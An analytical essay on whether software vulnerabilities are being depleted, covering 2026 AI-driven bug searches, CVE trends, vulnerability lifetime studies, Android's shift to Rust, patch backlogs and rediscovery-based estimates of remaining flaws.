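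OpenBSD's developers released a patch on 20 March 2026 (bluhm, 2026, *OpenBSD Errata*). It changed three lines of code, and the developers labelled it a reliability fix (Plura, *OpenBSD 7.9*). A count based on OpenBSD's own security labels would therefore leave out the best-known vulnerability that the search found. The flaw dates from 1998, when OpenBSD added the affected feature, but we cannot tell from the year alone whether it was already in version 2.3, the foundation version in Ozment and Schechter's study.

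Carlini and colleagues say that the 1,000 runs also produced "several dozen more findings", but in their account of the OpenBSD search they don't say how many were confirmed as vulnerabilities. They report that security contractors reviewed 198 vulnerability reports from across all projects and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of cases. It is not clear how many of those reports concerned OpenBSD.

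Searchers found only about eight OpenBSD vulnerabilities a year between late 2005 and 2020. If 40 of the new findings were genuine vulnerabilities, the new search would have matched about five years of earlier discoveries at around $500 per vulnerability. If most were harmless bugs, we could infer much less from the search about how many vulnerabilities remained.

OpenBSD's patches since then show no obvious surge. The 27-year-old flaw was number 25 on the patch list for version 7.8. The list for the next version, 7.9, had reached number 20 by 14 September 2026, according to OpenBSD. These lists are a crude measure, because one patch can fix several vulnerabilities and some patches have nothing to do with security. A better test would be to repeat the 1,000 runs with the same model on the patched code.

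Carlini and colleagues also searched FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video, in several hundred runs that cost about $10,000. They found several important vulnerabilities, including one that was 16 years old. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and records which slice each part belongs to. It used the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". If an attacker made a frame with 65,536 slices, one slice would get that number, and FFmpeg would write data outside the memory reserved for it.

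Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. Real videos use only a handful of slices per frame, and a fuzzer that makes random changes is very unlikely to produce tens of thousands, so more fuzzing of the same kind would probably not have found the flaw. Someone who read the code and noticed the two meanings of 65,535 could have worked out the necessary input directly. The flaw was close to being one of the 2,000 hidden ones in the example, although a careful human reader could also have found it.

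### Comparing methods on the same code

The effect of a method is easier to see when different methods search the same code. Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two least serious categories and only one that was more serious. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the same two categories and took full control of ten programs. Both models searched essentially the same pool of vulnerabilities, so most of the difference must come from the search. Some of it may come from a model doing more work in each run rather than from a better method.

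A team at Arizona State University had a similar experience with the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) reports that the team first found about 300 flaws with older GPT models. The total rose to about 600 after the team changed how the models worked through the code, and to about 1,000 after it trained them on the properties of known vulnerabilities. If the team had stopped after the first search, a drop in new finds might have looked like depletion. The researchers found flaws faster than they could write them up for the kernel's developers, so not all 1,000 have been confirmed and fixed.

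Some critics doubt that the newest model made the difference. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* cites tests by the security company AISLE in which all eight freely available models detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had publicised. If those models could have found the flaw on their own, its discovery was partly due to somebody finally using AI to look. The tests would be weaker evidence for this if the testers had shown the models which code to examine, since finding the right code is a large part of the work.

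The first Mythos scan of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, found far fewer vulnerabilities. daniel.haxx.se's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), by curl's maintainer, reports one. By then the project was already using AI to review code, and outside researchers were sending in many good reports of flaws they had found with AI. The low count is what one would expect if earlier AI searches had already led to fixes for most of the flaws that such tools can find. However, this is only one scan of one unusually well-checked program.

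### Record counts in 2026

Counts for the whole industry have also risen sharply. Business Standard (2026) reports that the US National Vulnerability Database, which is built on the CVE catalogue, recorded 45,207 vulnerabilities from January to 27 July 2026. That was close to the total for all of 2025, which was a record year. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 79,000. Business Standard expects roughly twice the 2025 total, which would require a faster pace. In November, Schneier (2026), in *AI Vulnerability Finding*, repeated a social media post that put the pace at about 100,000 for the year, but the post gave no source.

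Individual companies also set records. Oracle fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities in its July update, compared with 309 a year earlier. Microsoft disclosed 642 in July, nearly five times as many as in July 2025. WeLiveSecurity puts Microsoft's July figure at 622, after 169 in April, 118 in May and 571 in June. Only 208 of the June total were listed as Microsoft's own CVEs, so part of the increase depends on what the count includes.

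We cannot tell from such totals whether any particular pool is shrinking, because they combine old and new products and rise when more people search or when existing software is searched more thoroughly. The kind of flaw may also be changing. Kovacs (2026), summarizing an analysis by Google in *Google*, reports that vulnerabilities found by AI are more likely to let an attacker run code on someone else's machine.

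A high count of fixes is better evidence of depletion than a high count of finds, because a vulnerability stays in the pool until somebody fixes it. Oracle's 1,449 fixes removed flaws from its products, at least for customers who installed the update. When Anthropic published its results in April, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities that its model had found. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* describes open-source maintainers as overwhelmed by reports. The simple model's assumption that makers fix every find immediately is therefore now a poor one for many programs.

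The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use has not risen with the number found. Business Standard found no increase in the US government's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue by late July. One reason may be that software makers' own staff found many of the new flaws and fixed them before attackers knew about them. But the average time attackers took to exploit a vulnerability fell from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026, according to the security company Recorded Future.

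The number of exploited vulnerabilities has stayed flat, which is reassuring about the immediate danger but weak evidence about how many vulnerabilities remain. Attackers have only ever used a small share of the catalogued flaws, so more flaws would not necessarily lead to more attacks. The count also leaves out undetected attacks.

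## How old vulnerabilities are when they are found

Search effort affects the number of vulnerabilities people find more than it affects their age. If twice as many people search a program in the same way for a year, they find more flaws, but of about the same age. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, therefore prefer to measure a vulnerability's lifetime, the time from when it enters the code to when it is fixed.

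### Estimating a lifetime from the fix

Most researchers estimate lifetimes with the automatic method used in the longer OpenBSD study. They find the commit (a recorded code change) that last modified each line before a fix changed it, and measure the time from that commit to the fix.

The estimated age is too low if somebody edited the faulty line after the mistake, and too high if the line was harmless until a later change made it dangerous. *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (Qu, 2026) describes a Linux kernel bug whose age could be overestimated in this way. The kernel counts how many users an item in memory has. In August 2006, a developer removed a line that lowered this count but left one that raised it, so the kernel could never free some items. The code needed a check around the remaining line, which is older than the mistake.

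Alexopoulos and colleagues measured these errors on 1,171 vulnerabilities in Linux, the Apache httpd server and Chromium, the open-source code behind Google's Chrome browser. Other people had already traced the origins of these vulnerabilities, and the true lifetimes averaged 1,248 days. Using the most recent date among the changed lines underestimated that average by 347 days. Alexopoulos and colleagues instead averaged all the dates, giving more weight to commits that had touched more of the lines, and this method overestimated it by 117 days.

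Their errors for single vulnerabilities were much larger, with a standard deviation of more than 900 days, so the method works only for averages. They estimated a margin of error of about 395 days for a sample of 20 vulnerabilities and 176 days for 100. An older method for identifying the exact commit was right only about 40 per cent of the time.

The averages are too low because, as in the OpenBSD data, they leave out the flaws that nobody has found. Suppose new code adds ten easy and ten hard flaws a year for 20 years, and searchers take an average of two years to find an easy flaw and 50 years to find a hard one. The true average lifetime is 26 years, but the flaws they find in year 20 are 3.8 years old on average, because about 165 of the 200 hard flaws are still in the code.

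### Lifetimes in open-source projects

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, Li and Paxson (2017) examined 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. They dated each vulnerability from the latest earlier edit to the lines its fix changed, so their figures are minimums. In half of the projects, the median lifetime exceeded 438 days. A third of the vulnerabilities had lasted more than three years, and one in the Kerberos 5 login software had lasted over 21. About 6.5 per cent appeared to be less than ten days old, but Li and Paxson checked these by hand and found that recent edits to the same code had hidden their real age. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, which covers 3,663 vulnerabilities, also reports that half went unfixed for more than a year.

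Alexopoulos and colleagues studied fewer projects in more depth. They linked 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 projects to their fixes and could estimate lifetimes for 5,436 of them. The average lifetime was 1,501 days, or about four years, and the median was 1,078 days.

| Project | Average lifetime (days) | Median (days) | Trend over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 758 | 585 | Rising |
| FFmpeg | 1,092 | 846 | None |
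| Firefox | 1,339 | 1,082 | None |
| Linux kernel | 1,733 | 1,364 | Rising |
| QEMU | 1,744 | 1,554 | Rising, less data |
| Wireshark | 1,834 | 1,475 | None |
| Apache httpd | 1,900 | 1,576 | Rising |
| PostgreSQL | 2,337 | 2,140 | Rising, less data |
| OpenSSL | 2,602 | 2,509 | Rising, less data |
| PHP | 2,872 | 2,676 | Rising, less data |
| tcpdump | 3,169 | 3,236 | None |

On the 1,171 flaws with known origins, the two ways of choosing a date gave averages about 464 days apart, so the result depends heavily on the method. Differences between projects are a poor measure of their security, because a project with older code can have older flaws. Across all 11 projects, the average lifetime of the vulnerabilities fixed each year rose by about 43 days a year.

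Li and Paxson also found that some types of flaw last longer than others. The median was 230 days for SQL injection (a flaw in how a program queries a database) and 781 days for buffer overflows. Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant differences in how long types lasted within Linux, Chromium or Firefox. They concluded that the types in Li and Paxson's data differed mainly because some are more common in projects where all flaws last longer.

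Because they found no such differences, they suggest that all vulnerabilities in a project are about equally hard to find. The simple model makes the same assumption and predicts that lifetimes follow an exponential distribution in a program with a long, steady inflow of vulnerabilities. Alexopoulos and colleagues separately found that this distribution fits their data closely. An average of 1,501 days would then correspond to a b of about 0.24, close to the 0.2 in the earlier examples. But these data would not include flaws that no method of the time could detect.

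### The Linux kernel

Linux has the most detailed records, but recent estimates of the age of its bugs differ widely. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 1,976 days, or 5.4 years. Qu reports a median of 0.7 years and an average of 2.1 years.

The two analyses count different things. Przymus and colleagues studied 6,464 CVEs in six long-term versions of the kernel, which developers keep repairing for years, and counted each CVE separately in every version it affected. A flaw from 2010 could count six times, while one from 2024 might count once, which raises the median. Qu counted 125,183 bugs of all kinds, many of which developers caught soon after making them. Only 158 had a CVE identifier in the data. Neither figure is a good estimate for serious vulnerabilities alone. Even the CVEs include many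 minor bugs, because the kernel's team assigns a CVE to any change that fixes "a weakness or an unexpected result".

Przymus and colleagues found that the median age of vulnerabilities was 2,677 days in Linux 5.4 and 1,112 days in Linux 6.12, and concluded that developers fix newer kernels sooner. The release dates probably explain much of the difference more simply. A flaw usually has to be older than a version to be in it, and version 5.4 came out in 2019 and 6.12 in 2024. The medians differ by 4.3 years, close to the five years between the releases.

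Qu's figures seem to show that developers now find new bugs much faster, with the share found within a year rising from 0 per cent of those introduced in 2010 to 31 per cent for 2014 and 69 per cent for 2022. The 2010 figure is almost certainly an artefact of how Qu dated bugs, which was by a "Fixes" tag in which developers name the faulty commit. Developers began using the tag's present form in October 2013, according to the Linux news site LWN, and LWN's *Bugs fixed and introduced in each kernel release* lists no tagged fixes for the releases from 2005 to 2010. A bug from 2010 could hardly enter the data unless it survived for about three years.

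The rise since 2014 is more credible, though probably overstated. Qu's data end in January 2026, so they leave out bugs from 2022 that take more than about three and a half years to find. In the simple model, this omission alone would raise 31 per cent to about 43 per cent. Developers were also still adopting the tag in 2014. Some of the remaining increase probably comes from faster discovery, because large-scale fuzzing of the kernel began in this period.

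The ages also depend on who is searching. Pebblebed's *Who Writes the Bugs?*, based on the same data, lists one developer whose 1,242 fixes were for bugs averaging 0.5 years old and another whose 2,707 fixes were for bugs averaging 1.7 years old. If the second developer became more active, the average age would rise even if the code stayed the same.

### Why finds get older

The table applies the simple model to four cases in which the average age of the vulnerabilities found rises over ten years. New code adds 20 vulnerabilities a year and b is 0.2 unless a row gives a different value.

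| What happens | Average age of finds (years) | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| A program ages from 10 to 20 years | 3.4 → 4.6 | 86 → 98 |
| New code adds 5 per cent fewer flaws each year | 5.0 → 5.8 | 100 → 76 |
| Searchers do a quarter less work | 5.0 → 5.8 | 100 → 126 |
| A new method reaches previously hidden flaws | 5.0 → 7.0 | 300 → 170 |

The program in the first row started with no flaws. The flaws found in it get older as the program ages, because a flaw can't be older than the program. A ten-year-old program, for example, can't contain a 15-year-old flaw. Meanwhile, the searching gets no better or worse, and the pool of flaws grows slightly.

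The other programs are old enough for their pools to have settled at 100. The program in the last row also has 200 flaws that earlier methods could not find. These built up over 20 years at ten a year, and new code keeps adding them at that rate. When the new method arrives, the average age at discovery jumps to 8.3 years, then gradually falls as searchers clear the old flaws.

In this example, the pool shrinks by about a quarter with cleaner new code and grows by about a quarter with a weaker search, but the mix of ages is exactly the same in both cases. We therefore can't tell from the ages alone which is happening.

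Alexopoulos and colleagues thought they could rule out the more hopeful explanation of rising ages, that developers are fixing flaws faster than they add them. They expected this to change the shape of the age distribution, but it stayed exponential while the average rose, so they thought it more likely that developers were adding flaws at least as fast as they fixed them. The example with cleaner new code casts doubt on this argument. After ten years, its pool of flaws has shrunk by a quarter, but the ages are still within about two percentage points of an exponential distribution. That is within the 2.5 points that Alexopoulos and colleagues accepted as a good fit.

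Some of the rise in the average lifetime of Linux flaws also comes from the limits of its records. Linux's current code history begins in April 2005, and Alexopoulos and colleagues left out hand-traced flaws introduced before then. The flaws they included could therefore be at most about six years old if fixed in 2011, and about fifteen if fixed in 2020. The average lifetime of the hand-traced flaws rose by 155 days a year over that period. If the true average had stayed at five years, leaving out the older flaws would alone have produced a rise of about 70 days a year.

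An earlier count also casts doubt on a steep rise in age. Cook (2016), a Linux developer, found that more than 550 kernel vulnerabilities were roughly five years old on average, and noted that this had hardly changed since a smaller analysis in 2010. Ages in Linux may well have risen since 2016, but probably by less than the trend suggests.

### Comparing flaws with the code around them

Comparing the age of vulnerabilities with the age of the surrounding code helps to separate these explanations. If people found as many flaws per line in old code as in new, the vulnerabilities they found would on average be as old as the code. Alexopoulos and colleagues calculated the average age of all lines in Firefox, Chromium, Linux and httpd for each year. In all four, the vulnerabilities were younger than the code. Both ages mostly rose together, but in Chromium the code aged faster than the vulnerabilities.

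They read this as a sign that some old code is maturing and has few flaws left. It could also mean that people search new code harder. Alexopoulos and colleagues doubt that search effort differs much between old code and even older code, but they did not measure it.

A better test would count the vulnerabilities found per line in code of each age, and repeat the count every year. If the program is simply getting older, these rates should stay the same while the amount of old code grows. If developers are writing cleaner code, one-year-old code should have a lower rate than one-year-old code had in the past. A new search method should raise the rate in old code, probably in the places where people first use it. Researchers would still need to know how much effort went into searching each part, because otherwise code that was barely searched would look clean.

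The effect of a new method is hard to see in the ages alone, as fuzzing shows. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected fuzzing to uncover old memory errors at first and then catch new ones quickly, so that lifetimes would rise and then fall. They saw no such pattern in Linux, where memory errors followed the same trend as other flaws after modern fuzzers spread in about 2016. One reason may be that fuzzing kept reaching new areas of the kernel. One researcher reported a batch of flaws in the kernel's USB code in 2017 and a second batch in 2019, which included two flaws more than 13 years old. The study also included only flaws with CVEs, and most bugs found by the kernel's main fuzzer never received one.

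The AI searches of 2026 could provide a clearer test. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of CVEs fixed per Linux release has risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000. If AI tools are mainly finding old flaws, the average age of the flaws found should also have jumped, especially in code that fuzzers handle badly. The data from Qu and from Przymus and colleagues end too early to show whether it has.

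Old vulnerabilities show that earlier searches were incomplete. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its audits, survived decades of them, so long use and inspection cannot guarantee that code is free of vulnerabilities. But the age of the vulnerabilities being found is not evidence that as many remain as before. If a program gets no new code, the vulnerabilities found in it keep getting older even as the number remaining falls towards zero.

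## Whether new code replaces what fixes remove

Most widely used programs keep changing, so a product may not get safer even if repairs make its existing code safer. In OpenBSD, reports of flaws in the old code declined, but the density of flaws in newly written code showed no clear trend.

Under the simple model, the pool of vulnerabilities in a changing product settles at η/b. The inflow η is the amount of new code multiplied by the number of vulnerabilities per line. Developers can lower η by writing less code or by making fewer mistakes per line.

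For *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, ran the same automated checker on every change made to several thousand open-source projects over five years. A line written in 2020 was just as likely to introduce a potential vulnerability as one written in 2016. The checker treats old and new code alike, so recent flaws don't look rarer just because people have had less time to find them. But its alerts are only potential vulnerabilities, and it misses mistakes it has no rule for.

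Fixes can also add flaws, which the simple model doesn't include. *Process-based Indicators of Vulnerability Re-Introducing Code Changes* (2025) identified 76 changes that appeared to reintroduce vulnerabilities into ImageMagick, an image-processing program. Such changes have become rarer since 2017, which the study attributes to better development practices. Part of the decline could also be because recent mistakes haven't been found yet.

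### Android's change of language

Google's Android operating system is the nearest thing to an experiment on how new code adds vulnerabilities. In C and C++, programmers manage memory themselves, and a mistake such as writing past the end of a buffer can let an attacker take control. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Kotlin prevent most of these mistakes automatically. Around 2019, the Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code and left most of the old code in place (Google, 2024).

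Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019, according to The Hacker News (2025), and 85 in 2022, according to the security firm ThreatDown. The number rose slightly in 2023, but Google had counted only 27 by September 2024 and extrapolated this to 36 for the full year. Memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 76 per cent of all Android vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 the share fell below 20 per cent for the first time.

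If the counts and shares refer to the same list, Android's total fell by about half, from 293 to 150. But vulnerabilities of other kinds rose by roughly 60 per cent, from about 70 to 114. Google simulated the change by assuming that the code doubles every six years, which it considers typical of Android and similar projects. At that pace, the code would have grown by nearly 80 per cent in five years, so the other vulnerabilities roughly kept up with it.

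These other vulnerabilities serve as a rough control group. If fewer memory errors were found because people were searching Android less, fewer of the other flaws should have been found too. Their increase makes that explanation unlikely, although searchers could have moved from memory errors to other flaws.

The Rust code has also had very few memory-safety vulnerabilities. Google (2022) reported that about 21 per cent of Android 13's new C, C++ and Rust code was in Rust, and that nobody had yet found such a vulnerability in Android's 1.5 million lines of Rust. By late 2025, Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, and developers had found one, which they fixed before release. Vander Stoep puts the density at 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code.

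The comparison favours Rust because people have had longer to search the older code. If Android's Rust is two years old on average and a typical flaw lasts 2.5 years, people would have found a little over half of its flaws. Correcting for this would change the ratio by a factor of about two. The Rust density is also based on one find, so it could easily be several times too low. Neither error is large enough to explain a more than thousandfold difference.

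About 4 per cent of the Rust code, or 200,000 lines, is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things that the language otherwise forbids. If those lines were as faulty as C and C++ code, they alone would contain about 200 memory-safety vulnerabilities.

### Why the count fell so fast

The drop from 223 to 36 is almost too large for the change of language alone to explain. Google assumed an average lifetime of 2.5 years in its simulation, or a b of 0.4. Even if Google had stopped adding memory errors altogether in 2019, the simple model predicts that yearly finds would have fallen only to about 30 by 2024.

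Google kept adding vulnerabilities. In its own Android code, developers added far more C++ than Rust from 2020 to 2022, and about as much of each in 2024, according to Vander Stoep. If the number of vulnerabilities added each year had fallen steadily by half over the five years, the number found each year would have dropped only to about 160.

Google's results were also better than in its simulation, and the company suggests that its parallel efforts to make the unsafe code safer may have helped, though how much is unknown. Some protections stop attacks without removing flaws. For example, the one Rust vulnerability was a buffer overflow that attackers could not have exploited on devices with Android's hardened memory allocator. The allocator surrounds large blocks of memory with zones the program cannot access, so an overflow crashes the program instead of silently corrupting data. The crashes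 also helped developers find the flaw.

All the counts come from Google, which advocates this approach, and there was no comparable version of Android with new code still written in C++ to serve as a control. Even so, the size of the drop, the contrast with other flaws and the record of the Rust code make it likely that the change in language caused much of the decline.

Google attributes this to vulnerabilities decaying exponentially as code ages. From average vulnerability lifetimes, it estimates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. If a vulnerability lasts L years on average and all are equally easy to find, the share left after t years is e^(−t/L). The lower ratio uses an average lifetime of 4.1 years, from the study of 11 open-source projects, and the higher uses 2.5 years, from Android and Chromium.

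The same reasoning explains how memory errors can become rarer while the amount of unsafe code still grows. The number of unfixed flaws settles at a level that depends on how fast developers add unsafe code, not on how much already exists. Developers can therefore reduce that number by adding unsafe code more slowly, without rewriting the old code, as long as people keep finding and fixing its flaws.

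Google overstates the case when it says that the vast majority of vulnerabilities are in new or recently modified code. At an average lifetime of 4.1 years, about 30 per cent of vulnerabilities would be more than five years old when developers fixed them.

The averages also leave out flaws that nobody has found. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that an AI search of the Chrome browser found a vulnerability more than 13 years old. With an average lifetime of 2.5 years, about one flaw in 180 would survive that long, so one example in a large program is unsurprising. Many flaws that old would suggest that the ones earlier methods missed had not been disappearing at this rate.

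### Fixed releases of Debian

Debian is a free collection of tens of thousands of Linux software packages. Its developers accept only critical patches into a stable release, so most of the code barely changes for years. Alexopoulos, Habib and colleagues used these releases in *The Tip of the Iceberg* (2020) to test whether widely used software gets safer over time. They found no clear evidence that fixing bugs slowed the discovery of new vulnerabilities.

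*FOSS Security Study Summary* (Kumar, 2020) lists two further results from the Debian study. The share of severe vulnerabilities was falling, but their number showed no sign of decreasing. Prices in a bug bounty programme for open-source software also did not rise, although they might have if flaws were becoming harder to find.

In an earlier paper, *M-STAR* (Alexopoulos, Habib and colleagues, 2018), the same four researchers counted Debian 7's vulnerabilities per quarter from its release in May 2013 to November 2017 and found that the number rose. For about a year in the middle of that period, the counts may include some flaws that affected only Debian 8.

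They also examined what happened when new versions of two programs arrived. Vulnerability reports for version 5 of PHP, a language for building websites, rose from about four a quarter to about ten after version 7 appeared. Between January 2016 and November 2017, people found 93 vulnerabilities in version 7, 78 of which were also in version 5. Reports for version 7 of OpenJDK, an implementation of the Java platform, stayed at roughly 11 a quarter before and after version 8 appeared. Of the 38 vulnerabilities found in version 8 over six months of 2017, 36 also affected version 7.

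The 15 flaws found that were new in PHP 7 are probably only some of those its new code added, because people had less than two years to look and PHP vulnerabilities last almost eight years on average. At that pace, people would have found about a fifth of the new flaws, which would imply a total of about 70. If reports jumped because people were searching two and a half times as hard as usual, the total would be nearer 33. In either case, the 93 fixes would have outnumbered the new flaws. This rough calculation shows how the number of unfixed vulnerabilities could fall while reports more than doubled.

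The rising counts for Debian 7 are also weak evidence against depletion. A fixed release can gain vulnerabilities only through patches or updated packages, so if people find more each quarter, they are probably searching harder or using better methods. The study does show that depletion was too slow to outweigh the extra searching, even in Debian, which *New Approaches to Software Security Metrics and Measurements* (Alexopoulos, 2022) calls a best case because its releases are cautious.

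Figures for whole collections of software combine these effects with growth in the amount of software. Debian's stable release grew from 8,500 packages in 2002 to 52,000 in 2017, and the number of vulnerabilities rose too. The added packages cannot explain the whole increase, because the average number of vulnerabilities also rose among packages that had any in a given year. At the Linux company Red Hat, the number of products with known vulnerabilities also tended to grow between 1999 and 2024. *Vulnerability Patching Across Software Products and Software Components* (Ruohonen, Abdullahi and Tiwari, 2025) reports signs that this growth might be levelling off.

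Alexopoulos concluded from the Debian results that developers should put more effort into avoiding new vulnerabilities, for instance by using memory-safe languages. Evidence from Android supports that advice, even though the Debian counts do not establish that finding and fixing vulnerabilities had failed to reduce the number that remained.

### How AI could change the inflow

AI coding tools could change both the amount of new code and the number of flaws per line, which together determine the inflow. If AI doubled the amount of new code in the earlier example without changing the number of flaws per line, the inflow would rise from 20 to 40 a year and the pool would grow from 100 towards 200. To keep the inflow at 20, the AI would have to introduce half as many flaws per line as the people it replaced.

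A better search could more than compensate. If AI tools also made the search ten times better, the pool would settle at 20, but the maker would have to fix 40 vulnerabilities every year, twice as many as before.

Software makers can also use AI to review changes before release. If review stopped half of the new flaws, the pool would settle at half the size. Doubling the search effort would have the same effect on the pool, but review would also halve the number of flaws that need patches after release.

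Rust applies the same checks to human-written and AI-written code, so AI-written Rust should not bring back many memory errors. The checks offer much less protection against other mistakes, such as forgetting to verify that a user has permission to open a file. Mistakes other than memory errors accounted for about three quarters of Android's vulnerabilities in 2024.

We don't know whether AI will increase or reduce the number of new vulnerabilities overall. Testing samples of AI-written code can't settle this, because the answer depends on how many flaws end up in released software. Developers may correct or discard faulty code before release, but they may also release much more code than before.

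### When fixes fall behind

In Faghani's model, U counts only undiscovered vulnerabilities, and those found but not yet fixed form a backlog, B. While there is a backlog, it changes at the rate

dB/dt = θkbU − μ

Here k is how many times faster AI makes discovery, θ (theta) is the share of finds that need fixing, and μ (mu) is how many the maker can fix in a year. The backlog starts to grow when k exceeds μ/(θbU).

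Suppose the pool has settled at 100 vulnerabilities with an inflow of 20 a year, every vulnerability found needs fixing, and the maker can fix 30 a year. Any search more than 1.5 times as fast as the old one would then create a backlog. The table shows the effect of a search ten times as fast.

| Years after the new search begins | Undiscovered | Found but not fixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
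| 1 | 22 | 68 | 90 |
| 2 | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| 3 | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| 5 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The total falls by ten a year because the maker now fixes 30 flaws a year, when before it could fix only the 20 found by the old search. The number of flaws found jumps to 98 in the first year and drops to about 21 in the third, but the maker needs nine years to clear the backlog.

This overload is temporary because the maker can fix more flaws than new code adds. If AI-written code raised the inflow to 40 flaws a year, the backlog would eventually grow by ten a year no matter how good the search was. A faster search would only make the overload appear sooner.

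A backlog is more dangerous if attackers also use AI. Suppose that once a flaw is known, the software maker needs 30 days to fix it and attackers need 20 days to build an exploit. The attackers then have ten days to use it. If AI lets them build the exploit four times as fast, they have 25 days. Faghani also assumes that an overloaded team gets worse at deciding which flaws to fix first.

Faghani simulated these effects in networks of 260 connected systems, with discovery up to ten times faster than normal. Backlogs grew quickly once discoveries exceeded repair capacity. When discovery was eight times faster, doubling repair capacity reduced the simulated risk to 0.66, while dividing the network left it at 0.83. This weakens Faghani's argument that, in networks with a few highly connected hubs, dividing the network to slow the spread of a break-in can work better than faster repair alone.

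This result comes from a simulation rather than from measurements, and the simulation represents organisations repairing their own systems, not makers fixing their products. It can show when a backlog would form, but not how many makers are in that position.

Most of the findings that Anthropic reported in April 2026 were unpatched. That could have been the start of either a temporary or a lasting overload, since almost everything in a large batch of new reports is unfixed at first. Software makers could tell which it was by tracking their backlogs for several years and recording when the flawed code was written. If the overload were temporary, most of the flaws would come from old code and the backlog would eventually shrink. If it were lasting, the backlog would keep growing, and a growing share of it would come from recent code.

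## How often different people find the same vulnerability

A software maker can get some idea of how many vulnerabilities remain from how often different people find the same ones, because two people are more likely to find the same vulnerabilities when there are few to find. It cannot work this out from the number found and fixed.

### What counts as a rediscovery

A rediscovery rate is hard to interpret without knowing who found the flaws, how long others had to find them again and which flaws the researchers counted. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counts a flaw as rediscovered only if two different parties reported it, though one of them can be the maker's own automated testing system.

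Most records cover only the time between the first report and the patch, because people have little reason to report a flaw again once a patch is public. The recorded rate of rediscovery therefore depends partly on how fast the vendor issues patches. The records also leave out attackers' finds, which attackers never report.

Estimates of the rediscovery rate also depend on whether researchers include every flaw, only the severe ones, or only those with a named finder. They can also depend on whether researchers count flaws or reports. If one flaw out of ten gets five extra reports, the rediscovery rate is 10 per cent, but there are half as many duplicate reports as flaws.

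### Estimating the pool from the overlap

To estimate an animal population, biologists often catch some animals, mark them and let them go. They then catch a second batch and see how many carry a mark. This method is called capture and recapture. For software, the two batches are the flaws that two searchers find. If they find n₁ and n₂ flaws and have m in common, the estimated pool is

N = n₁n₂ / m

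Suppose one searcher finds 50 flaws and a second finds 40, including 10 that the first also found. The second searcher has found a fifth of the flaws the first one found. If the second searcher also found a fifth of all the flaws in the program, the program has 200 flaws, because 40 is a fifth of 200.

Chance alone makes this estimate rough. With 200 flaws and searches of this size, the overlap would usually be between 5 and 15, so the estimate could range from about 130 to 400.

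Unequal ease of finding causes a more serious error. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws, each of which a searcher has a 40 per cent chance of finding, and 1,000 hard ones with a 1 per cent chance. Two searchers each find about 50 flaws, 40 easy and 10 hard. They have about 16 in common, nearly all of them easy, so the formula gives about 155 when the real number is 1,100. In general, if both searchers have the same chance of finding any given flaw, the estimate comes out near

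N / (1 + c²)

where c is the standard deviation of those chances divided by their average. If all flaws are equally easy to find, c is zero and the estimate is right. In this example c² is about 6, so the estimate is about seven times too low.

The estimate is too high if searchers concentrate on different parts of the code. Suppose a browser has 100 flaws in the code that displays pages and 100 in its networking code. One searcher finds 40 per cent of the display flaws and 10 per cent of the networking flaws, and the other does the reverse. Each finds 50, but they have only eight in common, so the formula gives about 310 flaws instead of 200. If they searched entirely separate parts of the code, they would have no finds in common and the estimate would be infinite.

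Patching also reduces overlap. If the maker fixes the 50 flaws the first searcher found before the second searcher starts, the overlap is zero no matter how many flaws the software had.

### Rescorla's argument against disclosure

The chance of rediscovery also affects whether a flaw is worth reporting. Rescorla considers someone who has found a flaw that nobody else knows about. If the finder reports it, attackers can use the published patch to break into unpatched machines. He calls the cost of these break-ins C_pub.

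If the finder keeps quiet, there may be no attacks. But an attacker may find the flaw independently and use it in secret, at a cost of C_priv, until somebody notices. The maker then publishes a patch, and the public attacks follow as before. If p is the chance that an attacker finds the flaw, reporting it reduces the expected cost only if

p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

The table shows how harmful the secret attacks must be for reporting to pay.

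| Chance that an attacker finds the flaw | Reporting pays if secret attacks cost more than |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 times the public attacks |
| 10% | 9 times |
| 25% | 3 times |
| 50% | the same as the public attacks |
| 90% | a ninth of the public attacks |

Rescorla expects secret attacks to do less damage than public ones, because fewer attackers know about the flaw and somebody is likely to notice the attacks. He cites an estimate that a flaw is disclosed about a month, on average, after an attacker discovers it. On that view, reporting a flaw is worthwhile only if someone else is more likely than not to find it.

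He then argues that rediscovery is much less likely than that. If people find only some of a program's flaws during its lifetime, the chance that somebody will find a particular one again is at most

number found / total number

If searchers only ever find 50 of 1,000 flaws, the chance that someone else will find a particular flaw is at most 5 per cent. If the number of flaws is practically endless, that chance is close to zero and reporting a flaw does only harm.

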